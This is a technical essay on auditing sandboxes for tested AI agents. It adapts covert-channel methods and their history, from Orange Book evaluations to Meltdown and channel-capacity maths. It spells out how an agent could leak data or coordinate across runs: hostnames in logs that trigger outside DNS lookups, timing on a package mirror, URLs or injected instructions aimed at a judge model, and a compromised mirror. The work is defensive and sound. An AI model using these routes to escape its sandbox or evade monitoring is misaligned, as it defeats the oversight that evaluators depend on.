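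The channel to the outside goes through the logs. An agent runs a command that contains an invented host name under a domain that an outsider controls. The command doesn't have to contact anything. The collector finds the name in the log and looks it up, the resolver forwards the query, and the domain's name server receives whatever the agent put in the name. In the matrix, Label references log fields and modifies queried names, which Answer references. The closure therefore gives Answer an r for log fields, which every operation open to a run can modify.

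The Answer column starts with one mark and ends with eight, because the logs contain the results of everything the agents do. All seven new marks depend on Label, so the evaluators can remove them by having the collector take addresses from a fixed internal table. They can close the cache channel by deleting pages by age, regardless of what the runs fetch. After either change, the auditor should rebuild the matrix to check that the marks are gone and no others have appeared.

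### Covert flow trees and syntactic flow analysis

The matrix shows that run B could learn something from the fetch record, but not which operations to perform or in what order. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) presents a method that produces those sequences. The top of each tree is the goal of communicating through a particular attribute. To meet that goal, the sender must change the attribute and the receiver must recognise the change. The receiver can recognise it directly, with an operation that returns the attribute, or infer it from another attribute. Each inference adds a further recognition goal, and a branch ends when it reaches a usable operation or when no such operation exists.

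For the fetch record, the tree looks like this:

```
Communicate through the fetch record (both parts needed)
|-- Change the record: Browse, by run A
`-- Recognise the change (either way will do)
    |-- Directly: no operation available to a run
    `-- By inference from stored pages (both steps needed)
        |-- Trim changes stored pages according to the record
        `-- Recognise the change in stored pages: Browse, by run B
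```

The tree gives the sequence Browse, Trim, Browse, which an auditor can test on the real system. If an operation depends on an attribute that it also changes, the tree contains a loop, so the auditor limits how many times a path may repeat it. Kemmerer and Porras compared the trees with two accepted techniques on two example systems. Using the trees, they found every storage channel that the other techniques had found and one that those techniques had missed. Like the matrix, a tree can include only the attributes and operations that someone has listed.

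Syntactic flow analysis starts from the text of a program or a formal specification and identifies the information flow that each statement implies. For example, "a := b" moves information from *b* to *a*, and a conditional adds an implicit flow of the kind Denning described. The analyst gives each variable a security level, and a tool writes a formula for every flow, such as one requiring the level of *a* to be at least that of *b*. A theorem prover then tries to prove the formulas, and any it can't prove may indicate a channel.

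This is more mechanical than filling in a matrix, but it raises many false alarms. Internal variables often have no fixed level. The fetch record, for instance, contains traces of whichever runs used the cache that day. A tool that ignores the conditions under which a flow occurs will also report flows that the system's access checks prevent. Gligor mentions a twenty-line program in which one tool reported 117 illegal flows, all but one of them false.

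Syntactic analysis doesn't work well on English descriptions either. To use it on a sandbox, auditors would need source code or formal specifications for the mirror, cache, resolver, collector and host, and tools that can handle each one. It seems more practical for a small, purpose-built component, such as a proxy that passes only approved requests. For a first audit of a whole sandbox, the matrix is an easier start, and auditors can then use a tree to turn each suspicious row into a test.

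### Telemetry as an egress path

Evaluators can close most of these channels without harming the test, but they still need the transcript. They can't confine its content without making it useless, because most of it is the agent's own words, commands and results. If they allowed only a fixed set of phrases, the agent could send much less, but nobody could judge its behaviour from what remained.

Removing suspicious passages wouldn't solve this. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, forbids agents to send raw data streams, but its designers list several channels that remain in legitimate output. An agent can choose whether and when to make a call, how long to make an output, or which of several acceptable summaries to write. The designers propose sending requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to a standard size, limiting their rate and requiring fixed templates.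 These remedies suit a transcript much less than a score or a duration, which evaluators can round or reduce to "pass" or "fail".

In Kemmerer's terms, a run may legally communicate with staff. Dismissing every mark that leads from the run to the logs for that reason would be a mistake if someone who reads the logs then does something that others can observe. Telemetry code is also easy to leave out of an analysis. Gligor reports that much of the code on Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure system from the 1980s, had no counterpart in the formal specification. This included code for auditing, performance monitoring and debugging, which people considered irrelevant to the security policy even though its variables could provide storage channels.

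The auditor therefore has to check, for each log field, who reads it and whether that reader acts on it. The hypothetical sandbox might have readers like these.

| Log field | What the agent controls | Reader | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host names | The whole name | Label | Sends a lookup to an outside server |
| Commands and output | Nearly all the text | A model that judges the run | May open a web address in the text |
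| Failed package requests | The package name | Staff | May add the package to the mirror |
| Processor use | The approximate amount | A scheduling program | May move another run to a different host |
| Alerts | Whether one occurs | Staff on call | May stop this run or others |

Each reader that acts on what it reads should have its own column in the matrix. Some channels through these readers are slow and involve people, who add noise but don't close the channel. For example, if staff add missing packages on request, an agent in one run can ask for a particular package, and an agent in a later run can check whether it has been added.

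*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) shows how much freedom an automated reader can have. It includes the instructions for a judge, itself an agent, that checks whether a tested agent found a forbidden source of answers that the proxy had failed to block. The judge receives the tested agent's full trace and a log of all its web requests, and may use the internet if needed. If the trace suggests a download that is missing from the workspace, the instructions tell the judge to investigate further. These instructions are sensible for finding contamination, but the tested agent writes much of the trace and could include a web address it chose. If the judge opened that address, its owner would receive the tested agent's data in a request that bypassed that agent's proxy. The trace could also contain text meant to give the judge new instructions.

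Alerts are also an outbound channel. After its July incident, OpenAI expanded a monitoring system that examines agents' reasoning and actions and pages staff about the most severe cases. Those staff can stop the experiment, and the company is developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. An agent that deliberately set off an alert might therefore stop other runs as well as its own. Evaluators will probably want to accept this channel, because the alternative is to ignore alerts, but it belongs on the list of residual channels.

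One of *Airlock*'s goals is to stop a malicious agent from preventing or altering audit logs, which keeps the record accurate. But an accurate record of a command still contains everything the agent wrote in it, and a program that acts on the record can still carry the agent's message out of the sandbox.

The remedy is to restrict the readers. A program with an outside connection can receive only fields with a fixed format, such as a score or an error code from a short list. A person or program that needs the free text can read it in a place with no route out. A judge that needs both the free text and an outside connection should have its own sandbox and its own row of egress controls, as if it were another agent under test. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that sandboxing is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects. It lists access to a helper tool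 outside the sandbox as one of the failures, and both Label and an internet-connected judge are helpers of that kind.

### A second pass with the mirror compromised

The matrix so far relies on every service behaving as described, and OpenAI's package mirror did not. An auditor can't list unknown flaws but can ask what an agent would gain if a service had one.

If a formal specification did not define an operation's result, Kemmerer required the analyst to assume the worst and mark the operation as referencing every attribute. In a second pass, the auditor applies the same caution to a whole service, assuming that an agent in run A controls the mirror and can read and modify everything the mirror touches. This includes things that had no row in the original matrix because no run could reach them.

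| What the mirror touches | Agent's access in the design | Access through a compromised mirror | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved packages | Read | Read and modify | Into any run that installs an altered package |
| Other runs' builds | None | Read and modify | Between runs, through the files themselves |
| Registry connection | None | Send requests and read replies | To the outside and back |
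| The mirror's passwords | None | Read and use | Into any service that accepts them |
| Request records for the log collector | Cause true records | Forge or withhold records | None, but staff may not see the other routes |
| The mirror's own network settings | None | Modify | To any host that only those settings had blocked |

The registry connection changes the result most. In the first pass, the agent could reach an outside server only by having the collector look up a name, and replacing those lookups with an internal table closed the channel. In the second pass, that fix no longer helps because the agent can contact the registry through the mirror. The agent can also receive replies, so someone outside could send it instructions or solutions to the test.

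An altered package can run code as well as carry a message. When an agent in run B installs it, code from run A executes inside run B's container, with whatever access that container has. If the company's other teams install packages from the same mirror, the code could reach their machines too. In the first pass, the stored files seemed harmless because they had the label "same process sends and receives". That label depended on an access rule that the mirror enforced, and the rule no longer holds once the agent controls the mirror.

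If an agent takes over the package mirror, only controls enforced outside the mirror still work. If a separate firewall lets the mirror contact just one registry, the agent can still send that registry any data, but it cannot connect directly to another site. Splitting the mirror in two, as for noninterference, gives stronger protection. If the half that serves the runs cannot send anything to the half that downloads packages, an agent that takes over the serving half gains no connection to the registry. It could still alter packages for other runs, unless the evaluators give each run its own read-only copy.

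OpenAI says its redesigned architecture also assumes that any individual workload, service or machine may be compromised. Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce the restrictions, and additional technical controls aim to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. An auditor can check for this last protection by using the last row of the table to find out where the network settings are and who can change them.

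The auditor has to repeat this exercise for the cache, the resolver, the collector and the host. A compromised collector could send its own lookups and put any run's transcript in them. A compromised host would give the agent control of both containers, which removes any separation between the runs. An agent might also take over one service and use it to attack another. Each further compromise can only add marks to the matrix, so the auditor can find the worst case by assuming that all the services have failed, without examining every combination. The matrix then shows the connections and permissions that controls outside those services still enforce.

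### Missing rows and wrong descriptions

The worked matrix has a row for the host's processor load but none for how busy the mirror is, so it misses the timing channel in which one agent's bursts of downloads delay another's. The method would not reveal this gap, because closure cannot add a row. The UC Davis lecture notes call the method "comprehensive but incomplete" because it does not specify how the analyst finds the shared resources and the operations that use them.

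An auditor can also miss a channel by leaving an operation out of the matrix. The weekly update was left out because no run can request it or choose its packages, but a run can still interfere with it, because the update needs free space on the mirror's disk. If run A fills the disk first, the update may fail, and the registry's operator may notice that the usual downloads stopped partway. This would be an extremely slow channel to the outside. To find it, the auditor would need a column for the update, with an R for free space and an M for registry requests.

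More detailed sources can reveal more channels. Kemmerer warned that neither an English description nor a formal specification can uncover all of them, and recommended repeating the analysis on the code. In Gligor's comparison for one operating system, a matrix based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one of three variables. Readers can overlook effects even in code. For example, an ordinary instruction may cause a page fault, which makes the system bring data into memory and update a table that isn't named in the instruction. Hardware adds more attributes to the matrix. When two processors share a connection to memory, for instance, a program on one can slow down a program on the other even if each has its own cache.

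Designers can shorten the list by sharing fewer resources. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell that controls information flow for AI agents, runs each command in a sandbox with only the permitted folders and a single connection to a proxy. It clears inherited environment variables and uses separate namespaces to give each command its own view of system resources. An auditor still has to consider the proxy, the folders and the hardware, but has fewer other shared resources to find.

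The matrix also can't show that the deployed sandbox differs from the design. The design of *Flowsh* removes direct network access and sets variables that point programs to the proxy. If someone copied only the variables, ordinary tools would use the proxy, but any program that ignored the variables could connect directly. A matrix based on the intended design would be the same for this faulty sandbox as for the correct one.

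The blank cells can at least show where to look for such differences. If the blank under Execute for queried names is correct, no command in a container can make the resolver contact an outside server directly. To test this, an evaluator could switch off the log collector's lookups, look up an invented name from inside the container, and watch the name server for that name's domain. If a query arrives, either the description or the deployment is wrong. If none arrives, the blank holds only for that command and configuration, and the evaluator would have to repeat the test after the next software update or change to the network rules.

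## How channel analysis fared on real multilevel systems

Early multilevel systems leaked even when they enforced their access rules correctly. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a MITRE meeting about an experimental security kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. Millen had just proved that the kernel satisfied Bell and LaPadula's model, but its designer, Lee Schiller, explained that a high-level process could still signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct but missed this channel because the model did not treat the remaining quota as an object. Smith (2001), writing about a later system called LOCK, reports that experimenters quickly found such channels in several systems that enforced the rules.

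### What the evaluation criteria required

In August 1983 the US Defense Department's computer security center published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. Vendors submitted products to government evaluators, who placed each in a class. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) summarises what each class required for covert channels, and *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the number of evaluations. The counts below include repeat evaluations of new versions and a few network and database products.

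| Class | Channels the vendor had to look for | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | None | 33 |
| B1 | None | 28 |
| B2 | Storage channels | 6 |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | 5 |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels, using formal methods | 4 |

The access rules for classified data began at B1, but the requirements for covert channels began at B2, so a B1 system could have many channels that nobody had looked for. From B2 upward, the vendor had to estimate how fast each channel could carry data, deal with the faster ones and be able to log their use. Proctor and Neumann infer from the extra requirement at A1 that the informal methods accepted at B2 and B3 could miss channels. They add that formal methods tend to miss timing channels.

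Even A1, the highest class in the published criteria, required formal verification only of the design. Drafts had included a higher class, A2, for verification down to the source code, but the published version mentioned this only as a possibility beyond A1. In 1993 Gligor wrote that no formal method yet existed for matching the information flows in a specification with those in the code. The seL4 team eventually extended an information-flow proof to the code of one small kernel.

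Multics received a B2 rating, which did not require a search for timing channels. Multicians, a website about the system's history, describes one that a programmer demonstrated on Multics. It used page faults, the delays when a program needs data not yet loaded into memory. Nobody calculated its capacity, but for short messages it was about as fast as email. Closing it would have required extra bookkeeping and disk reads. Closing a similar channel that used demand for the processor would have required the scheduler to reserve time for the higher levels and leave the processor idle when they didn't use it.

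### Two techniques on the Secure Ada Target

*An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System Design* (Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues, 1987) compared noninterference with the shared resource matrix. The team applied both techniques to the same high-level model of Honeywell's Secure Ada Target, written in the specification language Gypsy, so neither had the advantage of a more detailed description. The team also had expertise in both, since Kemmerer had invented the matrix and Haigh and Young had worked on noninterference.

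The analysis uncovered covert channels, and the design did not quite satisfy noninterference. Gligor's 1993 assessment of the two techniques shows why an analyst might want both. Noninterference analysis avoids false reports of illegal flows and lets an analyst check one operation at a time. But it needs a formal specification or source code, and Gligor thought that doing it by hand might be impractical for a large trusted computing base. No tool available then could handle a system of significant size. He recommended the technique mainly for showing that trusted processes are isolated, rather than for kernels with many shared variables. Analysts did use it to find channels in LOCK, the Secure Ada Target's successor.

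The matrix doesn't require a security level for every internal variable, which removes a major source of false alarms. But an analyst can't use it to show that a single operation is secure by itself, so adding an operation to the system takes more work. The matrix also lists some potential channels that flow analysis would rule out automatically.

In an agent sandbox, noninterference suits the claim that two containers are isolated from each other, while the matrix is useful for a package mirror or log collector, which has many attributes that several runs can affect.

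### False alarms and effort on SCOMP and Secure Xenix

Automated flow analysis found real channels on SCOMP, Honeywell's A1 system, but most of its warnings were false. Gligor reports that the tool left 68 formulas unproven, of which 14 corresponded to covert channels. Analysts had to rule out the other 54 themselves.

Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran (1990), in *On the identification of covert storage channels in secure systems*, tried to reduce this work when analyzing the source code of Secure Xenix, IBM's version of Unix for personal computers. They first identified every kernel variable that programs could change or observe, directly or indirectly, through system calls. They applied the access rules only after they could tell which security levels each flow involved.

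Gligor illustrates the benefit of including access checks in the analysis with a Secure Xenix call for message queues. The call writes to a field called "mode" and returns information that depends on it. The code checks the caller's rights both before changing the field and before returning the information, so no illegal flow can occur. A purely syntactic tool would still flag this flow, while an analysis that includes those checks would not.

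The real channels in Secure Xenix were of two kinds. In a resource-exhaustion channel, the sender fills a shared resource, such as the system's table of open files or the mirror disk in the sandbox matrix. In an event-count channel, the sender changes a number without using anything up. Process identifiers can work this way, like the shared roll of tickets in the noninterference example. If the system numbers processes in order, a receiver can start two of them and learn from the gap how many others started in between.

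Distinguishing real channels from potential ones depended on small details. In Secure Xenix, starting a process changes the file table by raising the count of processes using a file. But it doesn't add an entry, so a sender can't use it to fill the table. Treating the count as a separate variable removes the false alarm.

Whether a channel works can also depend on the state of the system. In Unix, the "creat" call makes an empty file if the name is new, which leaves the number of free disk blocks unchanged. If the file already exists, the call empties it and frees its blocks. The sender can therefore transmit a 0 or a 1 by choosing a new or an existing name. A tester who tried only new names would conclude that the call could not be used to send anything.

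Analyzing Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. Working from manuals took much less effort but gave incomplete results. In Gligor's comparison, the matrix built from manuals also missed about a third of the relevant operations for a second variable. An automated analysis of the source code showed that more than half of the entries it did contain needed further marks. Automating the analysis also took work, because different languages need different tools and access rules differ between systems. A sandbox would need this work for its mirror, cache, resolver and collector, and at least some of it again after each update.

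### Timing channels and the VAX security kernel

B3 and A1 had required analysis of timing channels since 1983, but He and Gligor (1992), in *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code*, described the usual search for them as still ad hoc. They also found that two of Kemmerer's conditions were too strict. The sender doesn't need a clock, and the receiver doesn't need access to the resource that the sender changes. For example, the sender can use up a resource that other processes need, which changes how long they run and therefore when the receiver gets its turn. In a sandbox, one run could delay a second run's job, and a third run waiting behind that job could measure the delay.

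He and Gligor's method looks for branches and loops in the code whose conditions depend on something another process can change. Such a branch may take longer one way than the other. Deciding whether two pieces of code always take the same time is impossible in general, so He and Gligor assumed they never do and accepted some false alarms. The method cannot detect hardware channels, which may exist on one machine but not on another running the same software. According to He and Gligor, hardware channels usually have higher capacity than software channels.

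Digital Equipment faced both problems in the 1980s when it sought an A1 rating for a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, software that lets one computer run several complete operating systems. To deal with timing channels, the team developed fuzzy time, which makes the timing that programs observe less exact.

Some of the channels didn't require a clock. In 1991 Paul Karger and John Wray, who had worked on the kernel, described channels that use the order in which a disk serves requests. A disk has an arm that moves its read head between numbered cylinders, and a system can save time by first serving the requests that lie in the arm's path. Suppose the receiver reads cylinder 50, which leaves the arm there. The sender then reads cylinder 40 to send a 0, or cylinder 60 to send a 1. When the receiver requests cylinders 39 and 61 together, the disk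 returns cylinder 39 first if the arm had moved down to 40, or cylinder 61 first if it had moved up to 60.

The receiver only has to notice which answer arrives first, so making its clock less accurate doesn't block the channel. By the usual definitions, this looks like a storage channel, with the disk arm's position as the stored value, but the position affects the receiver only through delays. The classification mattered because a vendor seeking a B2 rating had to analyse only storage channels. A package mirror that reorders downloads for efficiency could have the same problem. One agent could influence the order by choosing what to download, and another could observe the order in which its own downloads arrive.

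A matrix can include the position of a disk arm, so the method could have found this channel. To find it, the analyst would have had to know that the arm's position was a shared attribute and how the system ordered disk requests.

Channel analysis had made the kernel harder to build, but Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small, according to Lipner. In *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) drew lessons from the project about access control, layering, minimization and verification. Access control needs a component that checks every access, can't be altered by untrusted programs and is simple enough to verify. Layering means building each part of the kernel only on the parts below it, and minimization means leaving out whatever the kernel doesn't need. These lessons all apply to a sandbox's package mirror, since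 general-purpose mirror software includes many features that a test never uses but an agent might attack.

### Leaks from shared processors

Companies later put far more strangers on shared hardware than the military had. In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues rented virtual machines from Amazon's cloud service and, with their best strategy, placed them on the same physical computers as chosen targets about 40% of the time. They could then send covert messages between virtual machines and estimate how busy a neighbour was, because the cloud's software kept each customer's memory separate but did not hide the effects of sharing a cache or a disk.

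An auditor's list of possible receivers may therefore be too short for an agent in a rented virtual machine. The receiver could be an unrelated customer's program on the same physical machine, which might never appear in the evaluators' network diagrams.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit a way processors save time. A processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded can stay in the cache. In Meltdown, a program tries to read memory that belongs to the operating system. The processor eventually blocks the read, but it may first use the secret value to choose which part of the program's own memory to load. The program then times its access to each part, and the fast one reveals the value. In Spectre, the attacker causes wrong predictions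 in another program, which leaves traces of that program's secrets in the cache.

Unlike the channels that Lampson and Kemmerer had studied, these attacks do not need a sender, so the program that owns the secret can be honest and contain no Trojan horse. In a sandbox, an agent might read a password from the host this way and then use it to access a service. Analysing only what the agent can transmit would miss the first step.

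Whether Meltdown and Spectre count as failures of channel analysis depends on how broadly one defines its scope. Gligor wrote in 1993 that a complete analysis should include the hardware, and a matrix can have a row for the contents of a cache. But processor manuals described the official results of instructions and gave little information about the traces that discarded work could leave. An analyst without access to the processor's internal design would not have known which marks to enter in the matrix, even after more work on the operating system's source code.

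### Proctor and Neumann's case for separate processors

Gligor's guide acknowledged that programs sharing processors, memory and other hardware will have covert channels whatever the specification. Proctor and Neumann had argued in 1992 that designers should stop trying to build practical multilevel processors. They accepted that the channels were hard to remove but thought designers could avoid sharing the processor.

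They did not think that slowing a channel made it acceptable. In one example, a channel carries a thousandth of a bit per second and gets a quarter of its bits wrong. Someone who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question can have it sent repeatedly, take the majority, and be 99% confident of the answer in about five hours. They thought developers who left such channels open were treating a channel that was too hard to remove as if it were also too hard to exploit.

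Proctor and Neumann accepted covert channels in some circumstances. If every user may see all the data, a channel adds no risk. A channel may also be acceptable if the data stops being secret before anyone can receive it, or if the system contains no Trojan horses. But to rule out Trojan horses, trained people must check every program and change, and the system can't have compilers or command interpreters that someone could use to create new code. An agent sandbox usually has both, and the agent's job is often to write programs, so this exception doesn't justify ignoring channels in evaluations.

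Proctor and Neumann's simplest alternative to a multilevel machine is a separate computer for each security level, with no electronic connection between them. This has no covert channels, but people have to carry data between computers or retype it. Proctor and Neumann conceded that such a system could be slow, expensive and inaccurate. Complicated manual procedures could also make accidental leaks frequent and deliberate ones easy to arrange. These drawbacks are the best argument for keeping multilevel machines, because an application that needs constant coordination between levels may be impractical without one.

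Proctor and Neumann proposed a distributed system in which each processor works at one security level, and only certain devices, such as disk drives and network interfaces, handle several levels. Many channels come from dynamic allocation, where one level's use of a resource affects how much the others get. To limit these channels, they suggested fixing the shares in advance, delaying changes to them, or having people make the changes. All three options waste some capacity, but they are more practical for a disk drive than for a general-purpose processor because a disk drive is much simpler.

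For agent evaluations, their proposal would give each run its own physical machine. This would remove the processor-load channel from the sandbox matrix and prevent one run from reading another's secrets through a shared cache. It would not close the channels through directory names on a shared mirror or host names in the logs. Evaluators would still have to give each run a fixed share of the mirror, or a mirror of its own. The cloud attacks and Spectre have strengthened the argument against sharing processors since 1992, but separate machines are still expensive for an organization that runs thousands of tests. Reserving them for the most capable agents or the most sensitive data may be reasonable.

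### Why the evaluations stopped

Most of the military's plans for highly secure commercial systems ended because few customers wanted the products. Lipner says commercial customers did not need the access rules for classified data and would not use them. IBM gave Secure Xenix to a consulting company, Trusted Information Systems, instead of continuing to sell it. By 1990, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems with completed evaluations at B2 or above. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998 were in classes that required channel analysis. A 1987 government policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", steered agencies and vendors towards a class that did not require it.

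The access policy was also a problem. Lipner cites the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, in which a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model was almost unusable for multilevel email. Designers could make such systems usable by adding trusted processes exempt from the rules, but those exceptions weakened the security guarantee. Better channel analysis would not have solved this problem. Transcripts are a similar exception in an agent sandbox.

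Scheduling caused other failures. If an analyst worked from finished manuals, the system was already built, so it could be too late to change an interface that caused a channel. Even a technically easy change could break existing programs. Source-code analysis needed highly skilled people, who were scarce. Gligor's official guide to the analysis appeared in November 1993, ten years after the criteria and three years after Digital had cancelled its evaluation. Sandbox builders can avoid some of these problems by analysing the design before they choose a mirror or a logging system, although they have little control over how public package installers work.

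The Common Criteria, an international standard, began replacing the Orange Book in 1999. Version 2 still required a separate covert channel analysis at the top three of its seven assurance levels. Version 3.1, from 2006, dropped this requirement and left covert channels to the general vulnerability analysis. By then, outside researchers had been finding flaws in commercial products for years, and Lipner reports that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. This is weak evidence against channel analysis, since so few of those products had undergone it and it was never designed to find ordinary programming errors. But an evaluator who only wanted to know whether an attacker could get through had good reason to spend more time looking for such errors.

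## Measuring how much a remaining channel can carry

An auditor who leaves a channel open needs to know how fast it could carry data. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) measures this rate using Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It uses Goguen and Meseguer's model to describe a machine and a security policy, which together define a communication channel, and takes the capacity of that channel as the rate of the leak.

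Whether a channel's rate is dangerous depends on the data being protected. At one bit per second, a password can leave a sandbox in minutes, while the weights of a large model would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### Counting the possible messages

On a noiseless channel, the receiver always sees the symbol that the sender chose. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t units of time to send. Choosing one of N messages conveys up to log₂ N bits, so the capacity in bits per unit of time is

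```
C  =  limit of  log₂ N(t) / t   as t grows
```

Millen's simplest example has two symbols, one lasting 1 unit of time and the other 2. For instance, a package mirror might answer run B in one unit when it is otherwise idle and in two when run A is downloading a package. An agent in A could then send a 0 by leaving the mirror idle and a 1 by downloading a package. A message lasting t units starts either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 units, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. The number of possible messages is therefore N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2), the rule for the Fibonacci numbers.

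| Time t | Possible messages N(t) | Bits per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 89 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 10,946 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.69 |

For long messages, each extra unit of time multiplies N(t) by a nearly constant factor x. Putting this into the rule gives x² = x + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of x, about 0.694 bits per unit. If a unit is a tenth of a second, the agents can exchange almost seven bits per second.

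To reach this rate, the sender has to use the quick symbol, 0, more often. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, each symbol carries one bit and takes 1.5 units on average, which gives 0.667 bits per unit. *Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) derives the best mixture, which is about 62% 0s. Each symbol then carries 0.96 bits but takes 1.38 units on average, which gives about 0.69 bits per unit.

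On a real system, the time to send a bit can depend on the previous bit. Gligor analyzes a Secure Xenix channel that uses a kernel table with an entry for each open file. The sender fills the table to send a 1 or leaves room in it to send a 0, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file. On an IBM personal computer, opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and switching from one program to the other and back took 6. Sending a bit therefore takes one of four different times, depending on that bit and the one before it.

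| Previous bit | Next bit | What the programs do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (table full) | 1 | The receiver tries to open a file and fails | 18.0 ms |
| 1 (table full) | 0 | The sender closes a file, then the receiver opens one and closes it | 18.4 ms |
| 0 (table has room) | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it | 18.2 ms |
| 0 (table has room) | 1 | The sender opens a file, then the receiver tries and fails | 30.0 ms |

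Millen's method uses one equation for each state of the table, and solving these equations gives a maximum of 47.6 bits per second. The calculation uses measured times and doesn't require building a working sender and receiver.

### Noise lowers the capacity

Other programs often disturb a channel, so that the receiver misreads some symbols. Shannon's theory handles this by subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty:

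```
C  =  maximum of  [ H(X) − H(X|Y) ] / E(T)
```

H(X) is the average information in a symbol the sender transmits. H(X|Y) is how uncertain the receiver still is about that symbol after seeing the output, and E(T) is the average time per symbol. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose how often to use each symbol.

*The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) adds noise to Millen's example. Other users' work delays every answer by a random amount, and the receiver stops waiting after two units of time and records a 1. A 1 therefore always arrives correctly, but a delayed 0 looks like a 1. By the paper's formula, the capacity falls from 0.69 bits per unit of time to about 0.45 if the receiver misreads a tenth of the 0s, to about 0.17 if it misreads half, and to zero only if it misreads all of them.

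Gligor reports that other programs running on the same machine can reduce a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%, but recommends ignoring this reduction when estimating the maximum, because the machine might be idle when someone uses the channel. The same advice seems right for sandboxes, since an agent in a long evaluation could wait for a quiet period.

### The rates that the US criteria accepted

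The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed any rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. According to the chapter, it did not seem appropriate to call a system secure if data could leak as fast as a common device normally produced output.

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria considers channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because every multilevel system has some slow channels deep in its design and slowing them further could be very expensive. Wherever possible, the system should be able to log the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

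These thresholds depended on the machines of the early 1980s. He and Gligor wrote in 1992 that most known software channels were already much faster than the criteria recommended, and they expected faster processors to widen the gap. The comparison with terminals is even more outdated, since an ordinary network connection now carries millions of bits per second, and a covert channel that fast would be unacceptable even though common devices match it.

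Gligor also objected that no specific policy justified the numbers, and that the right limit depends on the data. In one of his examples, an archive holds 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. Even at 10,000 bits per second, a single image takes over three minutes to leak and the whole archive takes 24 days. In the other, a 64-bit encryption key is used for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second, a rate that can be ignored under the criteria, the key leaks in under eleven minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system, so that the key would expire before all of it leaked.

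A log may show that someone used a channel without revealing what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. Many operations also have both innocent and covert uses. For example, a record of an agent's package requests would not show whether the agent chose the packages for the task or because their names encoded data.

### Longer delays and more noise

According to the capacity formula, increasing either the time per symbol or the receiver's uncertainty slows a channel. Gligor recommends delays for channels that depend on filling up a resource, because the system can delay the error message without delaying anything else. Programs rarely encounter that error in normal use, so the delay barely slows them.

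A simple average can underestimate how much a channel still carries after such a delay. Suppose Secure Xenix waited one second before reporting that its file table was full. An analyst who averaged the four new times and assumed equal numbers of 0s and 1s would estimate 1.9 bits per second. Millen's method gives 4.2 because it allows for a sender who chooses a code with few 1s. Capable agents could work out such a code themselves.

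Gligor puts the event-count channel through process numbers at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Assigning the numbers at random adds noise that reduces the rate to almost nothing, with negligible effect on performance. The same change would fix a sandbox service that gives out consecutive job numbers.

In other cases, noise makes the system nearly useless. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels – Here to Stay?*, describe a database where any participant can veto an update. A hostile program vetoes an update to send a 1 and allows it to send a 0. The system can hide this signal by making the other participants veto updates at random. With fifteen participants and a 20% chance of a random veto from each, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.03, but an honest update then needs 28 attempts on average. A package mirror that refused requests at random would slow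 honest agents in a similar way.

### Fuzzy time

Digital's fuzzy time was a response to a fast hardware channel, which Gray (1993) describes in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*. Several processors share one connection to memory, called a bus. In each millisecond, the sender signals a 1 by flooding the bus with requests or a 0 by making none. The receiver makes requests constantly and measures how quickly memory responds. The channel carries about 1,000 bits per second.

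Wei-Ming Hu of Digital described fuzzy time, in which the kernel delays anything a program could use as a clock, including timer signals and notices that a disk operation has finished. The kernel delivers these together at random moments that average 20 milliseconds apart, which limits the receiver to about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor also has its own random clock, so the sender can't detect when a reading begins.

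Hu's team built a sender and a receiver, ran them on the kernel and measured less than ten bits per second. Gray pointed out that such a test gives only a lower bound on capacity, because someone might find a faster method. Gray tried to calculate the true capacity but could not, because even a tenth of a second allows 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of signals, far too many for a computer to search for the best mixture of them.

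*Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (Trostle, 1993) used a theoretical model to predict a higher rate, about 50 bits per second, for a channel in a fuzzy-time system with the same 20-millisecond average. It suggested redesigning the scheduler to close or reduce the channel. Trostle may have modelled a different channel from the one Hu's team tested, but ten bits per second was still not a safe limit for the whole system.

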